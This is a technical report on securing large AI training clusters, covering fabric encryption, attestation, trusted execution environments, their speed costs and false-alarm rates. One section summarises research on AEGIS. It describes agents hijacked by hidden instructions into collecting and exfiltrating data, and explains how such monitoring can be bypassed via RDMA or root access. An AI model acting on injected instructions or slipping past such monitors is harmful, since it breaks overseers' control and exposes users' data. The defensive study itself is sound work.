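In cluster mode, each sender has its own key, but the key doesn't prove who sent a message. Every member holds a shared key, and anyone with that key and a member's identifier can compute that member's key. The only protection against impersonation is the hardware, which is supposed to keep the keys in a protected part of the card. An intruder who extracted the shared key from one card could read the whole group's traffic and pose as any member.

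Client-server mode protects clients from each other. It would suit a checkpoint store, which would need to store only one key to tell 10,000 nodes apart and apply different access rules to each. It is less suited to gradients, which nodes exchange as peers.

To expel a node from a domain, the management service either replaces the shared key or moves the other nodes to a new domain. Either way, the remaining members need a new key. The specification allows members to derive that key from the old one instead of receiving it, but the expelled node could do the same, so after an expulsion the service would have to send a fresh key.

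The consortium calls this a "zero trust" architecture, but it means only that endpoints do not trust the switches, which is much narrower than NIST's definition. Within a secure domain, Ultra Ethernet supports the enclave position. The encryption is optional, although heise online describes it as standard. The specification's reference default is a checksum, which detects accidental errors but not deliberate changes. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) contain only a small clarification about encryption, and their version history shows no change to the group design since the first release in 2025.

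Google's PSP uses a separate key for each connection but avoids storing most of them at the receiver. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* explains the method. Each network card generates a device key that nobody can read out of the hardware. When two machines connect, the receiver's card derives a key from its device key and an index number, and the receiver passes the derived key to the sender. Every packet carries the index, so the receiver's card can derive the key again when the packet arrives. The card needs the same small amount of memory for keys whether it has ten connections or 10,000. The sender still has to store a key for each connection, which is the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's main objection to PSP on large clusters.

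| Scheme, with 10,000 endpoints | Keys a node stores | What a correct tag proves | What an intruder gains from one node's keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra Ethernet, direct or cluster mode | 1 | A member of the group sent the packet | All traffic in the group |
| Ultra Ethernet, client-server mode | 1 | Which client sent it | That client's traffic, or every client's if the node is the server |
| PSP | 1 device key, plus 1 for each outgoing connection | Which connection it belongs to | That node's own connections |
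| Stored pairwise keys | Up to 9,999 | Which node sent it | That node's own connections |

PSP doesn't establish who is at the other end of a connection. It also has no standard method for exchanging keys, though the Linux documentation suggests TLS as one option. If the nodes present their certificates during that exchange, the operator can identify the sender and the connection is private. Google Cloud uses PSP for traffic within and between its data centres, so separate keys are evidently workable on a very large network. But Linux currently supports PSP only for TCP connections, so an operator can't simply switch it on for the RDMA traffic that carries gradients.

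### Filtering on a separate network card

An intruder with root privileges can turn off a firewall in the host's operating system. Some network cards, often called data processing units, have their own processors, memory and operating system. The operator can configure such a card over the management network and give the host no control over it. The card compares each packet's source, destination and type with rules for the current job, then passes or drops the packet. It can also limit how much data the host sends or receives.

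This check is probably the most useful network check against a node that an attacker already controls. It stops the intruder from using the host's connection to scan the management network, submit work to other nodes' schedulers or send packets under another node's address. Limiting how much data each node can read would help protect checkpoints, because a pipeline node that holds 125 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte model does not need to read all 2 terabytes after a restart.

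Such a card could also close the gap in Ultra Ethernet's threat model. If the management service delivered keys and job numbers straight to the card, an attacker would need more than control of the host's kernel to change them. The specification leaves the delivery method open, so manufacturers and operators can decide whether to do this.

A filter on the network card cannot detect false data in permitted traffic, so false gradients get through if they go to the right partners in the right format. It also cannot filter traffic that bypasses the card, such as traffic over NVLink within a rack or through the management controller's own network port. The card is also a computer with its own firmware, usually the same on every node, so a single flaw could disable the filter across the cluster.

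### Trusted execution environments

The checks so far leave an intruder with root privileges free to read the host's own memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor or accelerator that the host's software cannot read. Recent server processors can protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and some accelerators have a corresponding mode. The use of this hardware is called confidential computing. A training job could use it as follows:

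1. The hardware starts the training program in a protected region and measures its code.
2. The region sends a signed report of the measurement to a service that holds the key to the weights.
3. The service compares the report with a list of approved programs and releases the key only if it finds a match.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected region, and encrypts every checkpoint before handing it to the host.

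Without this protection, an intruder who controls one node's operating system can steal the model if the job has every node gather all the weights layer by layer. When both the processor and the accelerator are protected, the intruder sees only encrypted data and can't directly alter the calculation. Stealing the model then requires finding a flaw in the protected program or in the hardware. A checkpoint copied from storage is also useless without the key.

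Confidential computing still leaves a good deal unprotected:

- **The program itself.** Training software is large and depends on many outside packages. If the operator approves a poisoned package, it runs inside the protected region with full access to the weights.
- **The truth of the inputs.** The hardware computes correctly on whatever it receives, including poisoned text and false gradients from other nodes.
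- **The age of the data.** The host still handles storage, and could return an old checkpoint that decrypts perfectly well. Unless the program can check the version against a record that the host cannot change, it would resume training from the wrong point.
- **Availability.** The host can pause the program, starve it of data or shut it down.
- **Patterns.** The host can see the size and timing of transfers, which may reveal something about the model's structure.
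- **The path between devices.** Ultra Ethernet's encryption ends at the network card, and the specification does not cover the rest of the way to the accelerator. Hoefler and colleagues recommend combining it with TDISP, a standard for protecting the connection between a device and a protected virtual machine.

Physical attacks and the misuse of approved operations remain problems too, as the SL5 draft acknowledges.

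### When an attacker takes over a trusted node

The main objection to per-node checks is that an attacker may take over a node after it has passed them. Suppose on the tenth day of a run, someone gains root access to a node through a flaw in the program that loads training data. The node's certificate is still valid, and its security chip still signs with the right key. The boot measurements are unchanged because the node has not restarted. The running job has already supplied the correct job number and memory keys, and the network card encrypts the intruder's packets just as it encrypts the training program's.

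The objection is therefore correct about every check that establishes identity, but it is much weaker against checks that limit what an identified node may do. A separate card still blocks destinations outside the job, the storage service can refuse a request for last month's checkpoint, and a TEE hides the weights from the host. These limits don't stop a node from misusing permissions that the job needs. For example, no check on the connection can stop a node from sending a false gradient to the right partner with the right key.

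An operator can respond by repeating the attestation while the job runs. Repeating only the boot measurement adds little because it mainly reveals a restart with different software. Linux can also measure each program file before running it. If an intruder installs a new tool, Linux adds the tool's hash to the chip's register before running it. The next report then contains an unexpected value, which the intruder cannot remove without a restart.

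These measurements still miss a lot. An attacker who injects code into the memory of a running program may never run a new file. Much training software is written in Python, so the measured program may be the approved Python interpreter, while the attacker's instructions are in a text file it reads. An attacker who controls the kernel can also prevent further measurements. There is also always a gap between reports. At 400 gigabits per second, a node can send 3 terabytes in a minute, so even checks once a minute would leave time to copy the 2-terabyte model to another machine in the cluster.

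### Valid identity and unauthorised behaviour

AI agents raise the same problem even when nobody has broken into the node. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that work on a supercomputer with a user's full permissions. An attacker can hide instructions in material the agent reads, causing it to collect data it was never meant to use and send that data out through the encrypted connection to its language model. The agent's login is valid and it has permission to open the files, so ordinary access checks do not detect the attack.

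The AEGIS system checks each agent's behaviour against a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes that its task requires. Small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel record what the agent does, and every second the node sends a signed report to a central verifier. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, revoke its access to files, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

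Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks. In three, hidden instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary folder shared with another user's job, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent placed data where a second could pick it up and send it out. AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials and raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. The median delay before detection was about half a second with reports every second and 5 seconds with reports every 10 seconds, mostly because the test started each attack midway between two reports. With reports every second, the verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time, but in a worst-case test the monitoring programs made constant file reading take 28% longer.

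On recorded versions of the same attacks, three conventional defences each caught two of the four, and another caught none. AEGIS caught all four, partly because its detectors closely match those attacks. When the researchers removed any one of its four specialised detectors, exactly one attack got through, and with only basic rules about file locations, the system caught none. These tests therefore don't show how well it would handle a fifth kind of attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a profile leaves a gap if it omits something important.

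AEGIS would need substantial changes before it could protect a training job. The team ran the complete system on a single node and studied larger numbers of agents only in a controlled test environment. AEGIS relies on an honest kernel and scheduler, so it addresses a hijacked program on a healthy node. An intruder with root privileges could disable it. It also watches six kinds of request to the operating system, and RDMA transfers use none of them once the connection is open, so an agent or intruder could move data over the fabric without appearing in the reports. In the tests, the median amount of data sent out before detection was at most 519 bytes, but a 400-gigabit link can carry 25 gigabytes in half a second.

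The idea may suit training better than it suits agents, because a training job repeats nearly the same steps thousands of times. A node that reads from storage between checkpoints, or sends twice its usual volume of data, should be easy to spot, but a false gradient of the normal size would still look normal.

### Attacks and checks compared

The table shows each check's effect if it works as designed. "Limits" means the check makes the attack harder or reduces the damage, and a dash means it has little or no effect.

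| Attack | Certificate | Attestation | Partition | Memory key | Link encryption | Separate card | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strange machine joins the fabric | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Stops | Limits | – |
| Someone reads or alters traffic on the way | – | – | – | – | Stops, if end to end | – | – |
| A node runs altered firmware | – | Limits | – | – | – | Limits | Limits |
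| A compromised node contacts another job | – | – | Limits | Limits | Stops, if each job has its own key | Stops | – |
| One member of a job poses as another | Limits | – | – | – | Stops, if each connection has its own key | Stops | – |
| An intruder with root privileges copies weights from memory | – | – | – | – | – | Limits | Stops |
| A flaw in the training program exposes the weights | – | – | – | – | – | Limits | – |
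| A compromised node reads whole checkpoints | – | – | – | – | – | Limits | Limits |
| A member sends false gradients | – | – | – | – | – | – | Limits |
| An intruder reaches other nodes through the management controller | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

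## What internal checks cost in training speed

The usual objection to checks between nodes, that they slow training too much, is stronger for checks that run more often. A check at the start of a job runs once in weeks of training, while encryption adds work to every packet.

### How often a check runs

Nodes present certificates, attest their state and exchange keys before the first training step. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up that adds no delay to later requests. If these checks took two minutes in total, they would use about 0.005% of a 30-day run.

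The time spent on start-up checks matters more when a job restarts often. Salpekar and colleagues give a failure rate of one every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. If each recovery included 20 seconds of checks and the whole job waited for them, the job would lose about 1.9% of its time. An operator can avoid most of this loss by checking spare nodes while they are idle, or by letting only the affected replica wait.

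Loading data into protected hardware can take much longer than the checks. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, loaded a model of about 63 gigabytes into a B300 accelerator with confidential computing switched on. The standard loading software took 287 seconds, and a version they rewrote for this hardware took 8.4 seconds. If every accelerator had to load that much after each failure, the standard software would take more than a quarter of the 18 minutes between failures, and the rewritten version less than 1%.

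An operator may also want to repeat attestation during a run. This need not interrupt training, because a separate security chip does the signing. If a check did pause the accelerators, it would slow training far less if all the nodes paused at once. Suppose each of 10,000 nodes pauses for 10 milliseconds once a minute. If they pause at random moments, there is about an 80% chance at any given time that at least one node is paused, which would badly slow a job whose nodes constantly wait for each other. If they all pause together, the job loses only 0.02% of its time.

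Even some checks on every packet have almost no effect on training speed. Network cards already compare partition labels and memory keys as part of normal operation, so stricter settings don't slow them down. Heer and colleagues also added a small machine-learning model to a network card to check every packet of RDMA traffic for executable programs. The model takes 44 nanoseconds for each piece of a packet and runs alongside the card's normal processing, which takes longer, so it had no measurable effect on speed at 100 gigabits per second. It caught about 98% of packets that consisted entirely of program code, but it would not recognise a false gradient.

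The performance objection therefore applies mainly to encrypting and authenticating the data itself, and to the protected memory regions that confidential computing uses.

### How computation hides communication

Accelerators can often compute and communicate at the same time. The length of a training step is therefore

step time = *C* + *N* − *H*

where *C* is the time for computation, *N* the time for communication, and *H* the part of the communication that takes place while the accelerators are still computing. With 8 seconds of computation and 5 of communication, 4 of them hidden, a step takes 9 seconds.

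If encryption cuts the usable bandwidth by 10%, communication takes 5 / 0.9 = 5.56 seconds. The accelerators can still hide only 4 seconds of that behind computation, so the step takes 9.56 seconds, 6.2% longer, and the job completes 5.8% fewer steps per hour. If computation could hide all the communication, it would also hide the extra 0.56 seconds, and encryption would not slow the step. The loss of bandwidth alone is therefore a poor predictor of the loss of training speed.

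How much communication delay a job can hide depends on what computation is waiting for the data. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer, so the accelerators can combine that layer's gradients while they work on earlier ones. When several accelerators share the computation of each layer, they usually have to combine their results before the next layer can start, so they can hide very little of that delay. These exchanges usually stay inside a server or rack, so slowing the traffic there often delays a job the most.

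Jobs in which each node stores only a share of the weights are somewhere in between. A node can request the next layer's weights while it computes the current one, but this works only if the network keeps up. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the network accounts for most of the time these exchanges take when they cross between nodes.

With faster accelerators, encryption slows training by a larger percentage unless the links improve as well. If new chips halve the computation in the example to 4 seconds, and it still hides 4 seconds of communication, a step takes 5 seconds. The same 10% cut in bandwidth then makes the step 11% longer.

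### Why small messages suffer more

The time to send a message is roughly a fixed delay plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth, and encryption can affect both the delay and the bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured these effects on B200 accelerators joined by NVLink. Turning on confidential computing raised the delay for a very short write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds and reduced all-reduce speed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. That is a 16% loss of speed, although the paper gives it as 10%.

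As a rough illustration, take these delays and speeds for two messages of different sizes:

| Message | Without encryption | With encryption | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 megabytes | 274 microseconds | 335 microseconds | 22% |
| 100 kilobytes | 4.2 microseconds | 15.1 microseconds | 3.6 times as long |

Lower bandwidth accounts for about four-fifths of the extra time for the large message, but nearly all of the extra time for the small one comes from the fixed delay, which faster encryption hardware would not necessarily reduce. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for small exchanges between Blackwell accelerators. The delay was nearly the same, 9 to 13 microseconds, on the older Hopper generation, which does not encrypt NVLink. They conclude that most of the delay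 comes from setting up each operation in confidential mode, and that the exact cause is inside the manufacturer's closed firmware.

In Asad and Grunseid's tests, internal checks slowed the training of a mixture-of-experts model no more than that of an ordinary model. A mixture of experts is particularly exposed to this slowdown because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, which may be on different accelerators, and so produces many small transfers. Training may have avoided a greater slowdown because it handles many tokens at once and can group them into larger messages.

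The number of messages also explains the most alarming published result. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four protected GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an old language model. But the manufacturer had not yet released the software for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers emulated it by encrypting the data with programs running on the GPUs, which is much slower than using dedicated circuits.

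Lee and colleagues found that grouping gradients into fewer, larger transfers greatly reduced the slowdown from encryption. GPT-2-XL originally performed 142 all-reduces in each step. With four GPUs, each all-reduce required 12 cryptographic operations per GPU, for a total of 1,704. In a test with two GPUs, grouping the gradients cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. The encryption overhead per transfer rose by a factor of 1.6, but the total overhead fell by 90%. On four GPUs, the same change reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times. An operator who turns on encryption without changing the message sizes may therefore slow training far more than necessary.

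### Encrypting the network between servers

Older studies support the view that encryption is too slow for supercomputer traffic. *CryptMPI* (2020) tested a cluster with 40-gigabit InfiniBand and found that straightforward encryption in software could take up most of the communication time, even on processors with special instructions for it. *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020) added encryption to direct messages and four collective operations, but not to all-reduce. A ring all-reduce is especially demanding because each node has to decrypt the running total, add its own values and encrypt the result before passing it on.

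Later tests moved the work out of the processor. Where the encryption runs makes an enormous difference:

| Where encryption runs | Speed of the link | Best encrypted speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 cores of a server processor | 100 gigabits per second | About 29 | Heer and colleagues |
| A programmable switch | 40 gigabits per second | 1.9 | Bångsbo and colleagues |
| A reprogrammable chip on the network card | 100 gigabits per second | About 100 | Heer and colleagues |

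The switch result comes from *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026), in which RDMA without encryption reached 37.2 gigabits per second on the same equipment. The switch had no encryption circuits, so each packet had to pass through it ten times for every 16 bytes of data. A 4-kilobyte packet, a common size in training, would need 2,560 passes. The method also produces the same output for identical blocks of data, which can reveal patterns, and it doesn't detect changes to a packet. Encrypting in an ordinary switch is therefore a poor option for training.

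On the network card, by contrast, Heer and colleagues added only 25 nanoseconds of delay. Suppose a ring of 1,000 nodes incurs this delay twice at every stage, once to encrypt and once to decrypt. A ring all-reduce has 1,998 stages, so the extra delay is about 0.1 milliseconds. If none of this delay overlapped with computation, 1,000 such operations would add 0.1 seconds to a 20-second step, or 0.5%.

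Encryption also adds a header and an authentication tag to each packet. If these take up 40 bytes, they use about 1% of the bandwidth with 4-kilobyte packets. In the 9-second example, that makes the step about 0.6% longer.

These figures describe an experimental card at 100 gigabits per second, but a training cluster needs more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists 400 gigabits per second for current InfiniBand and 800 for the double connections used in clusters of H100 accelerators. Heer and colleagues say that the encryption circuits on commercial BlueField cards could not encrypt data as fast as the cards' links could carry it, citing their own early tests and a 2022 study of the BlueField-2. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) reports that a BlueField card encrypted internet traffic ten times as fast as software did, but that comparison doesn't show whether the card can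 keep up with its link.

Encryption at full link speed is clearly possible, since the experimental design requires no exotic hardware. An operator still has to test the card it intends to buy, at full speed and with the message sizes of a real job. If the card can encrypt only 300 gigabits per second on a 400-gigabit link, the 5 seconds of communication in the example become 6.67, and the step takes 19% longer.

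### Confidential computing inside one server

Confidential computing protects more than the links, so it adds overhead beyond encryption. The processor and accelerators can no longer read each other's private memory directly, so data and commands between them pass through a shared staging area in encrypted form. The arithmetic still runs at nearly full speed. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of the normal rate on a B300.

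The table gives independent measurements of training on servers with eight accelerators. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the next one, Blackwell. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, so it uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning.

| Accelerators | Training workload | Speed lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 41-billion-weight model, two-byte numbers | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
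| B200 | The same model, one-byte numbers | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 10% | Asad and Grunseid |
| H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% | Verma and Drean |
| B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% | Verma and Drean |

"Speed lost" means the reduction in training throughput. Asad and Grunseid instead report the increase in step time, which gives larger numbers for the same results (13%, 24% and 11%). For the first model, a step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95.

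They attribute the whole loss to encrypted communication between accelerators. Under the step-time model, lower bandwidth alone may not explain it. Slowing all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second would add 1.85 seconds to a step only if communication took about 10 of the original 13.95 seconds. That is possible but seems high, so the fixed overhead of each operation probably contributes too.

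The loss of a feature called multicast may also contribute to the slowdown. Normally, the switch that connects the accelerators can add up their gradients, so each accelerator sends its data roughly once. Without multicast, eight accelerators in a ring each have to send 1.75 times as much. Verma and Drean explain that Blackwell's confidential mode keeps readable data from the switch, so the switch can no longer do the addition. This is good for security, but faster encryption would not bring the feature back.

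Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted, yet training on it still lost 18% to 32% of its speed, so a large part of the slowdown must come from somewhere else, such as the protected path between processor and accelerator. Verma and Drean found on a B300 that starting a single task on the accelerator took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and a training step can involve thousands of these starts. LoRA probably slows down the most because it does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination. An operator who encrypted only the links, without the rest of confidential computing, might therefore lose considerably less speed than the table suggests.

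It is harder to explain why encryption slows training so much on the B200 with one-byte numbers. The paper's explanation is that faster arithmetic shortens the step, so encrypted communication takes up a larger share of it. But even without encryption, the step took 14.5 seconds with one-byte numbers, slightly longer than the 13.95 seconds with two-byte numbers. Something in the software may have been inefficient both with and without encryption.

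None of these tests closely resembles a frontier training run. Each used a single server, and Verma and Drean made only one run in each mode, usually measuring 80 to 100 steps. Both pairs of researchers work for confidential-computing companies, Confidential.ai and Tinfoil. They would benefit from reporting small slowdowns, which makes losses of 10% to 30% more believable.

### Why figures for running a model don't carry over

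Most of the favourable figures come from inference, in which a finished model answers requests. NVIDIA reports that confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% on a B300 server running a 397-billion-weight model. For the older Hopper generation, NVIDIA advertised "full 8-GPU performance" in its protected mode. Neither claim is based on a measurement of training.

Independent results for inference vary much more. Asad and Grunseid found a loss of about 1.5% on four B200s and 3% on eight with carefully tuned software, but 34% to 39% on a single accelerator with unmodified software. Yin and Wang found losses of 13% to 27% in several tests on the B300. In one of those tests, changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss. In the worst case that Verma and Drean measured, with a single user and short prompts, the delay between tokens more than doubled.

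The software matters so much because a model generates text one token at a time, and the processor has to coordinate every token. If the processor waits for each small transfer to finish, the accelerator sits idle. Better software can keep those waits from holding up the accelerator. Training spends more of its time on large calculations and on exchanges between accelerators, so the same improvements help less. Asad and Grunseid therefore advise operators to budget for training separately, and they regard the 10% to 13% increase in its step time as a hardware limit.

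Slowdowns measured on inference still matter for some training jobs. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so part of the training cluster runs inference. An operator would need to measure the slowdown separately for inference and for weight updates.

### Confidential computing across many servers

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the network between confidential servers. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on their system blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between network card and accelerator. Data moving between accelerators in different servers must therefore pass through both servers' processors. They did not measure how much this slows a job.

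The encrypted path between processor and accelerator was found to carry about 10 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit network card can carry 50. If every accelerator has its own card, sending traffic over the encrypted path cuts the available bandwidth to about a fifth. If all the communication in the 9-second example crosses between servers, it would then take roughly 25 seconds instead of 5. Even if the accelerators overlapped as much of it as possible with computation, the step would still take about 25 seconds, nearly three times as long as before.

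Better software could reduce this slowdown. Yin and Wang raised the processor-to-accelerator transfer speed to about 34 gigabytes per second by dividing the transfer among several processes. At that rate, the same communication would take 7.4 seconds, and the step would take between 8 and 11.4 seconds, depending on how much of the communication the accelerators could overlap with computation. The step would probably take longer in practice, because the processors would also have to handle network encryption. NVIDIA notes that its confidential containers don't cover network security outside the protected hardware.

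TDISP, the standard for connecting devices directly to protected memory, is supposed to remove the detour. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to work again if both the accelerator and the network card support TDISP, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and drivers. Until an operator has them, full confidential computing is impractical for a training job that depends on fast exchanges between servers.

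### Which links an operator can encrypt

The claim that internal encryption is impractical is weak for the management network, because the accelerators don't wait for most of its traffic. Checkpoint traffic is heavier but still manageable. If a job splits an 8-terabyte checkpoint across 1,000 nodes, each node encrypts 8 gigabytes. At the 3.6 gigabytes per second that Heer and colleagues achieved in software, this takes 2.2 seconds and could run in the background.

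The claim is also out of date as a general statement about the network between servers. It was reasonable when processors had to do the encryption, as in the older supercomputer studies. Ian Lee's *HPC STX Outbrief* (2025) summarises a meeting of about 60 specialists in the security of US government supercomputers, who saw a trend towards encrypting in hardware. GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit* reports that Yang Guo, who leads NIST's working group on supercomputer security, said efficient encryption can improve security without affecting performance. He may well be right for cards that encrypt at full speed, but an operator with older cards could still lose a good deal of performance.

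The performance objection is strongest for the links between accelerators inside a server or rack. On current hardware, encrypting them requires turning on confidential computing as a whole, which reduced training speed by 10% to 21% in measurements of full training. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a 12% reduction is equivalent to losing the work of 12,000. An operator might accept that to protect a model that a state is trying to steal, but it is a serious drawback for a company competing to finish first.

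Newer hardware may reduce the slowdown from encryption. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators from the generation after Blackwell, encrypts every connection between its processors and accelerators, including all of NVLink. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models, but includes no training measurements. Each Rubin accelerator has twice the NVLink bandwidth of a Blackwell accelerator and 2.5 times the peak speed for low-precision inference. If training computation also becomes about 2.5 times as fast, communication will take up a larger share of each step, and encryption will have to take a smaller share of bandwidth than on Blackwell to keep the slowdown the same.

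## What each design costs to run

A synchronous training job stops when it loses a node, so shutting out a healthy node by mistake wastes as much training time as a real breakdown. The total time lost depends on how often this happens and how long the job takes to resume.

### How often large jobs stop

Large jobs stop often even without security checks. The usual reference is Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, although automated recovery kept more than 90% of the time useful (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). Two newer accounts come from smaller clusters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the training of that company's first open model, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster that runs Lablup's management software. Salpekar and colleagues give figures for Meta's later, larger jobs.

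| Training job | GPUs | Interruptions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 480 | 23 in 1,294 hours | 56 hours |
| Reflection AI | 6,144 | 103 in 20.2 days | 4.7 hours |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | About 2.6 hours |
| Meta, largest scale | About 100,000 | 80 per day | 18 minutes |

Larger training jobs stop more often mostly because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour. But size may not explain the whole increase. If the failure rate per server at 32,000 GPUs also held at 100,000, the larger job would stop every 50 minutes instead of every 18.

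In Reflection AI's run, the median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new training step, and the job then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. The company estimates that a restart typically loses roughly an hour. The job crashed again 19 times before it was back at full speed. Lablup's cluster took 33 minutes on average to reload, and each failure also destroyed about an hour of work done since the last checkpoint.

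### What a false alarm costs

Suppose that a job runs on 10,000 nodes and that each needless exclusion costs half an hour. If each node raises *f* false alarms per day, the job loses this share of its time:

10,000 × *f* × 0.5 / 24

The last column of the table assumes a much faster recovery.

| False alarms | Job stops | Time lost at 30 minutes each | Time lost at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
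| 1 per 100,000 node-days | Once in 10 days | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 per 10,000 node-days | Once a day | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 per 1,000 node-days | 10 times a day | 21% | 2.1% |

Even at the worst of these rates, a given node raises a false alarm only once in 2.7 years. False alarms at that rate could still take as much time from this job as the worst slowdown measured for full training under confidential computing.

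Frequent checks must almost never raise false alarms. A check that runs on every node once a minute runs 14.4 million times a day across the cluster. If one in a million of those checks raises a false alarm, the job stops about 14 times a day and loses 30% of its time. Reaching the best rate in the table requires no more than one false alarm in 144 million checks. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. For example, the AEGIS monitoring system raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

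False alarms can also occur on many nodes at once. If an operator updates the firmware but forgets to add its measurement to the approved list, every node fails attestation at the next check. This causes only one stop, but it lasts until somebody finds the mistake, and spare nodes don't help because they fail too.

Half an hour is probably too pessimistic for a cluster this large, though. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, ordinary faults would stop a 10,000-node job 23 times a day. If each stop lasted half an hour, the job would lose 48% of its time even without security checks. An operator who runs such a job successfully must already have shortened the stops considerably. Meta's method, which restarts only the affected replica, cut the stall to about 3 minutes. With stalls that short, ten false alarms a day would take 2.1% of the job's time, plus the work of one replica in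 ten or twenty while it recovers. The false-alarm objection is therefore strongest for operators with slow recovery, and they can weaken it by speeding up recovery, which they need to do anyway.

### Cheaper ways to act on an alarm

Excluding a node is least disruptive before a job starts, when operators already test hardware. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a scheduler that first runs a small multiplication on the assigned GPUs. If the test fails, the scheduler withdraws the machine and moves the job elsewhere. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) describes similar tests for a supercomputer, where a flexible job can then go ahead without the unhealthy nodes. Attestation could run at the same point, where a false alarm would tie up a spare node but waste hardly any training time.

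Spare nodes shorten the wait for a replacement during a run. Salpekar and colleagues found that the wait could take up to five minutes when the job returned all its GPUs to the company's private cloud, and much less when standby machines were ready. The job still has to reconnect and reload. *PHOENIX* (2026) is designed to avoid most of that work by saving a checkpoint in memory at every step and swapping in a new node without a full restart.

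False alarms require few spare nodes. If the operator excludes ten nodes a day and investigates each for three days, 30 nodes are out of use at any time, or 0.3% of the cluster. But the spares have to be available when needed. Lablup's cluster had three spares for a 60-node job, and they were often busy with other work.

Fast recovery can conflict with tight access limits. In Meta's system, a recovering GPU copies the model's state directly from a healthy replica, usually in less time than a 20-second training step. Nodes must therefore send weights to a machine that joined moments earlier. An operator could let each new node copy only the part it will train, but would have to grant that permission within seconds.

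The operator can also wait for the next checkpoint before removing the node. The job must still restart, but it repeats no work, and one restart can remove several nodes. Removing ten nodes together once a day reduces the loss from 21% to 2.1%. However, waiting gives a real intruder more time. Meta's system writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. In the earlier example of a job that gathers its weights layer by layer, that was long enough to copy the whole model. The operator can reduce the danger by immediately cutting the node's access to storage and the management network, leaving only its training connections open.

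Operators already remove slow nodes on suspicion. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that combines monitoring during the run with separate tests of suspect nodes, and reports that the average training step fell from 17 seconds to 10. Removing a slow node is worthwhile because every other node was waiting for it. Removing a compromised node that works at normal speed doesn't make training faster, so only security can justify it.

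Finally, an alarm can notify a person. False alarms then take up staff time instead of training time. At one false alarm per 100,000 node-days, staff would have about 37 to investigate in a year, which is manageable. At one per 1,000 node-days, they would have 3,650 and might easily dismiss a real alarm. People also respond more slowly than software, particularly at night, and an intruder could do a lot of damage in the meantime. Lablup found that when staff restarted the job by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours and the maximum was 53 hours.

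### What supercomputer specialists expected

For their 2024 study, *High Performance Computing Infrastructure and Zero Trust Architecture*, Tyson Macaulay and Daksha Bhasker interviewed supercomputer owners and other experts about the effort that zero trust would require. Haddock (2025) summarises their results in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing*, written for SealingTech, a cybersecurity company.

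The study combines two official frameworks. A maturity model from the US agency CISA divides zero trust into five pillars and grades an organisation's progress in each from "traditional" to "optimal". NIST's framework divides a supercomputer into four zones.

| Pillar | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Identity | The optimal level would probably be prohibitively expensive, very complex and a hindrance to users |
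| Devices | False alarms from automated checks could interrupt jobs in the management, computing and storage zones |
| Networks | Encryption between all processes would need costly key management, with its own staff, procedures and licences |
| Applications and workloads | Continuous assessment would have a very large effect on speed, memory use and usability |
| Data | The higher levels would seriously slow the machine |

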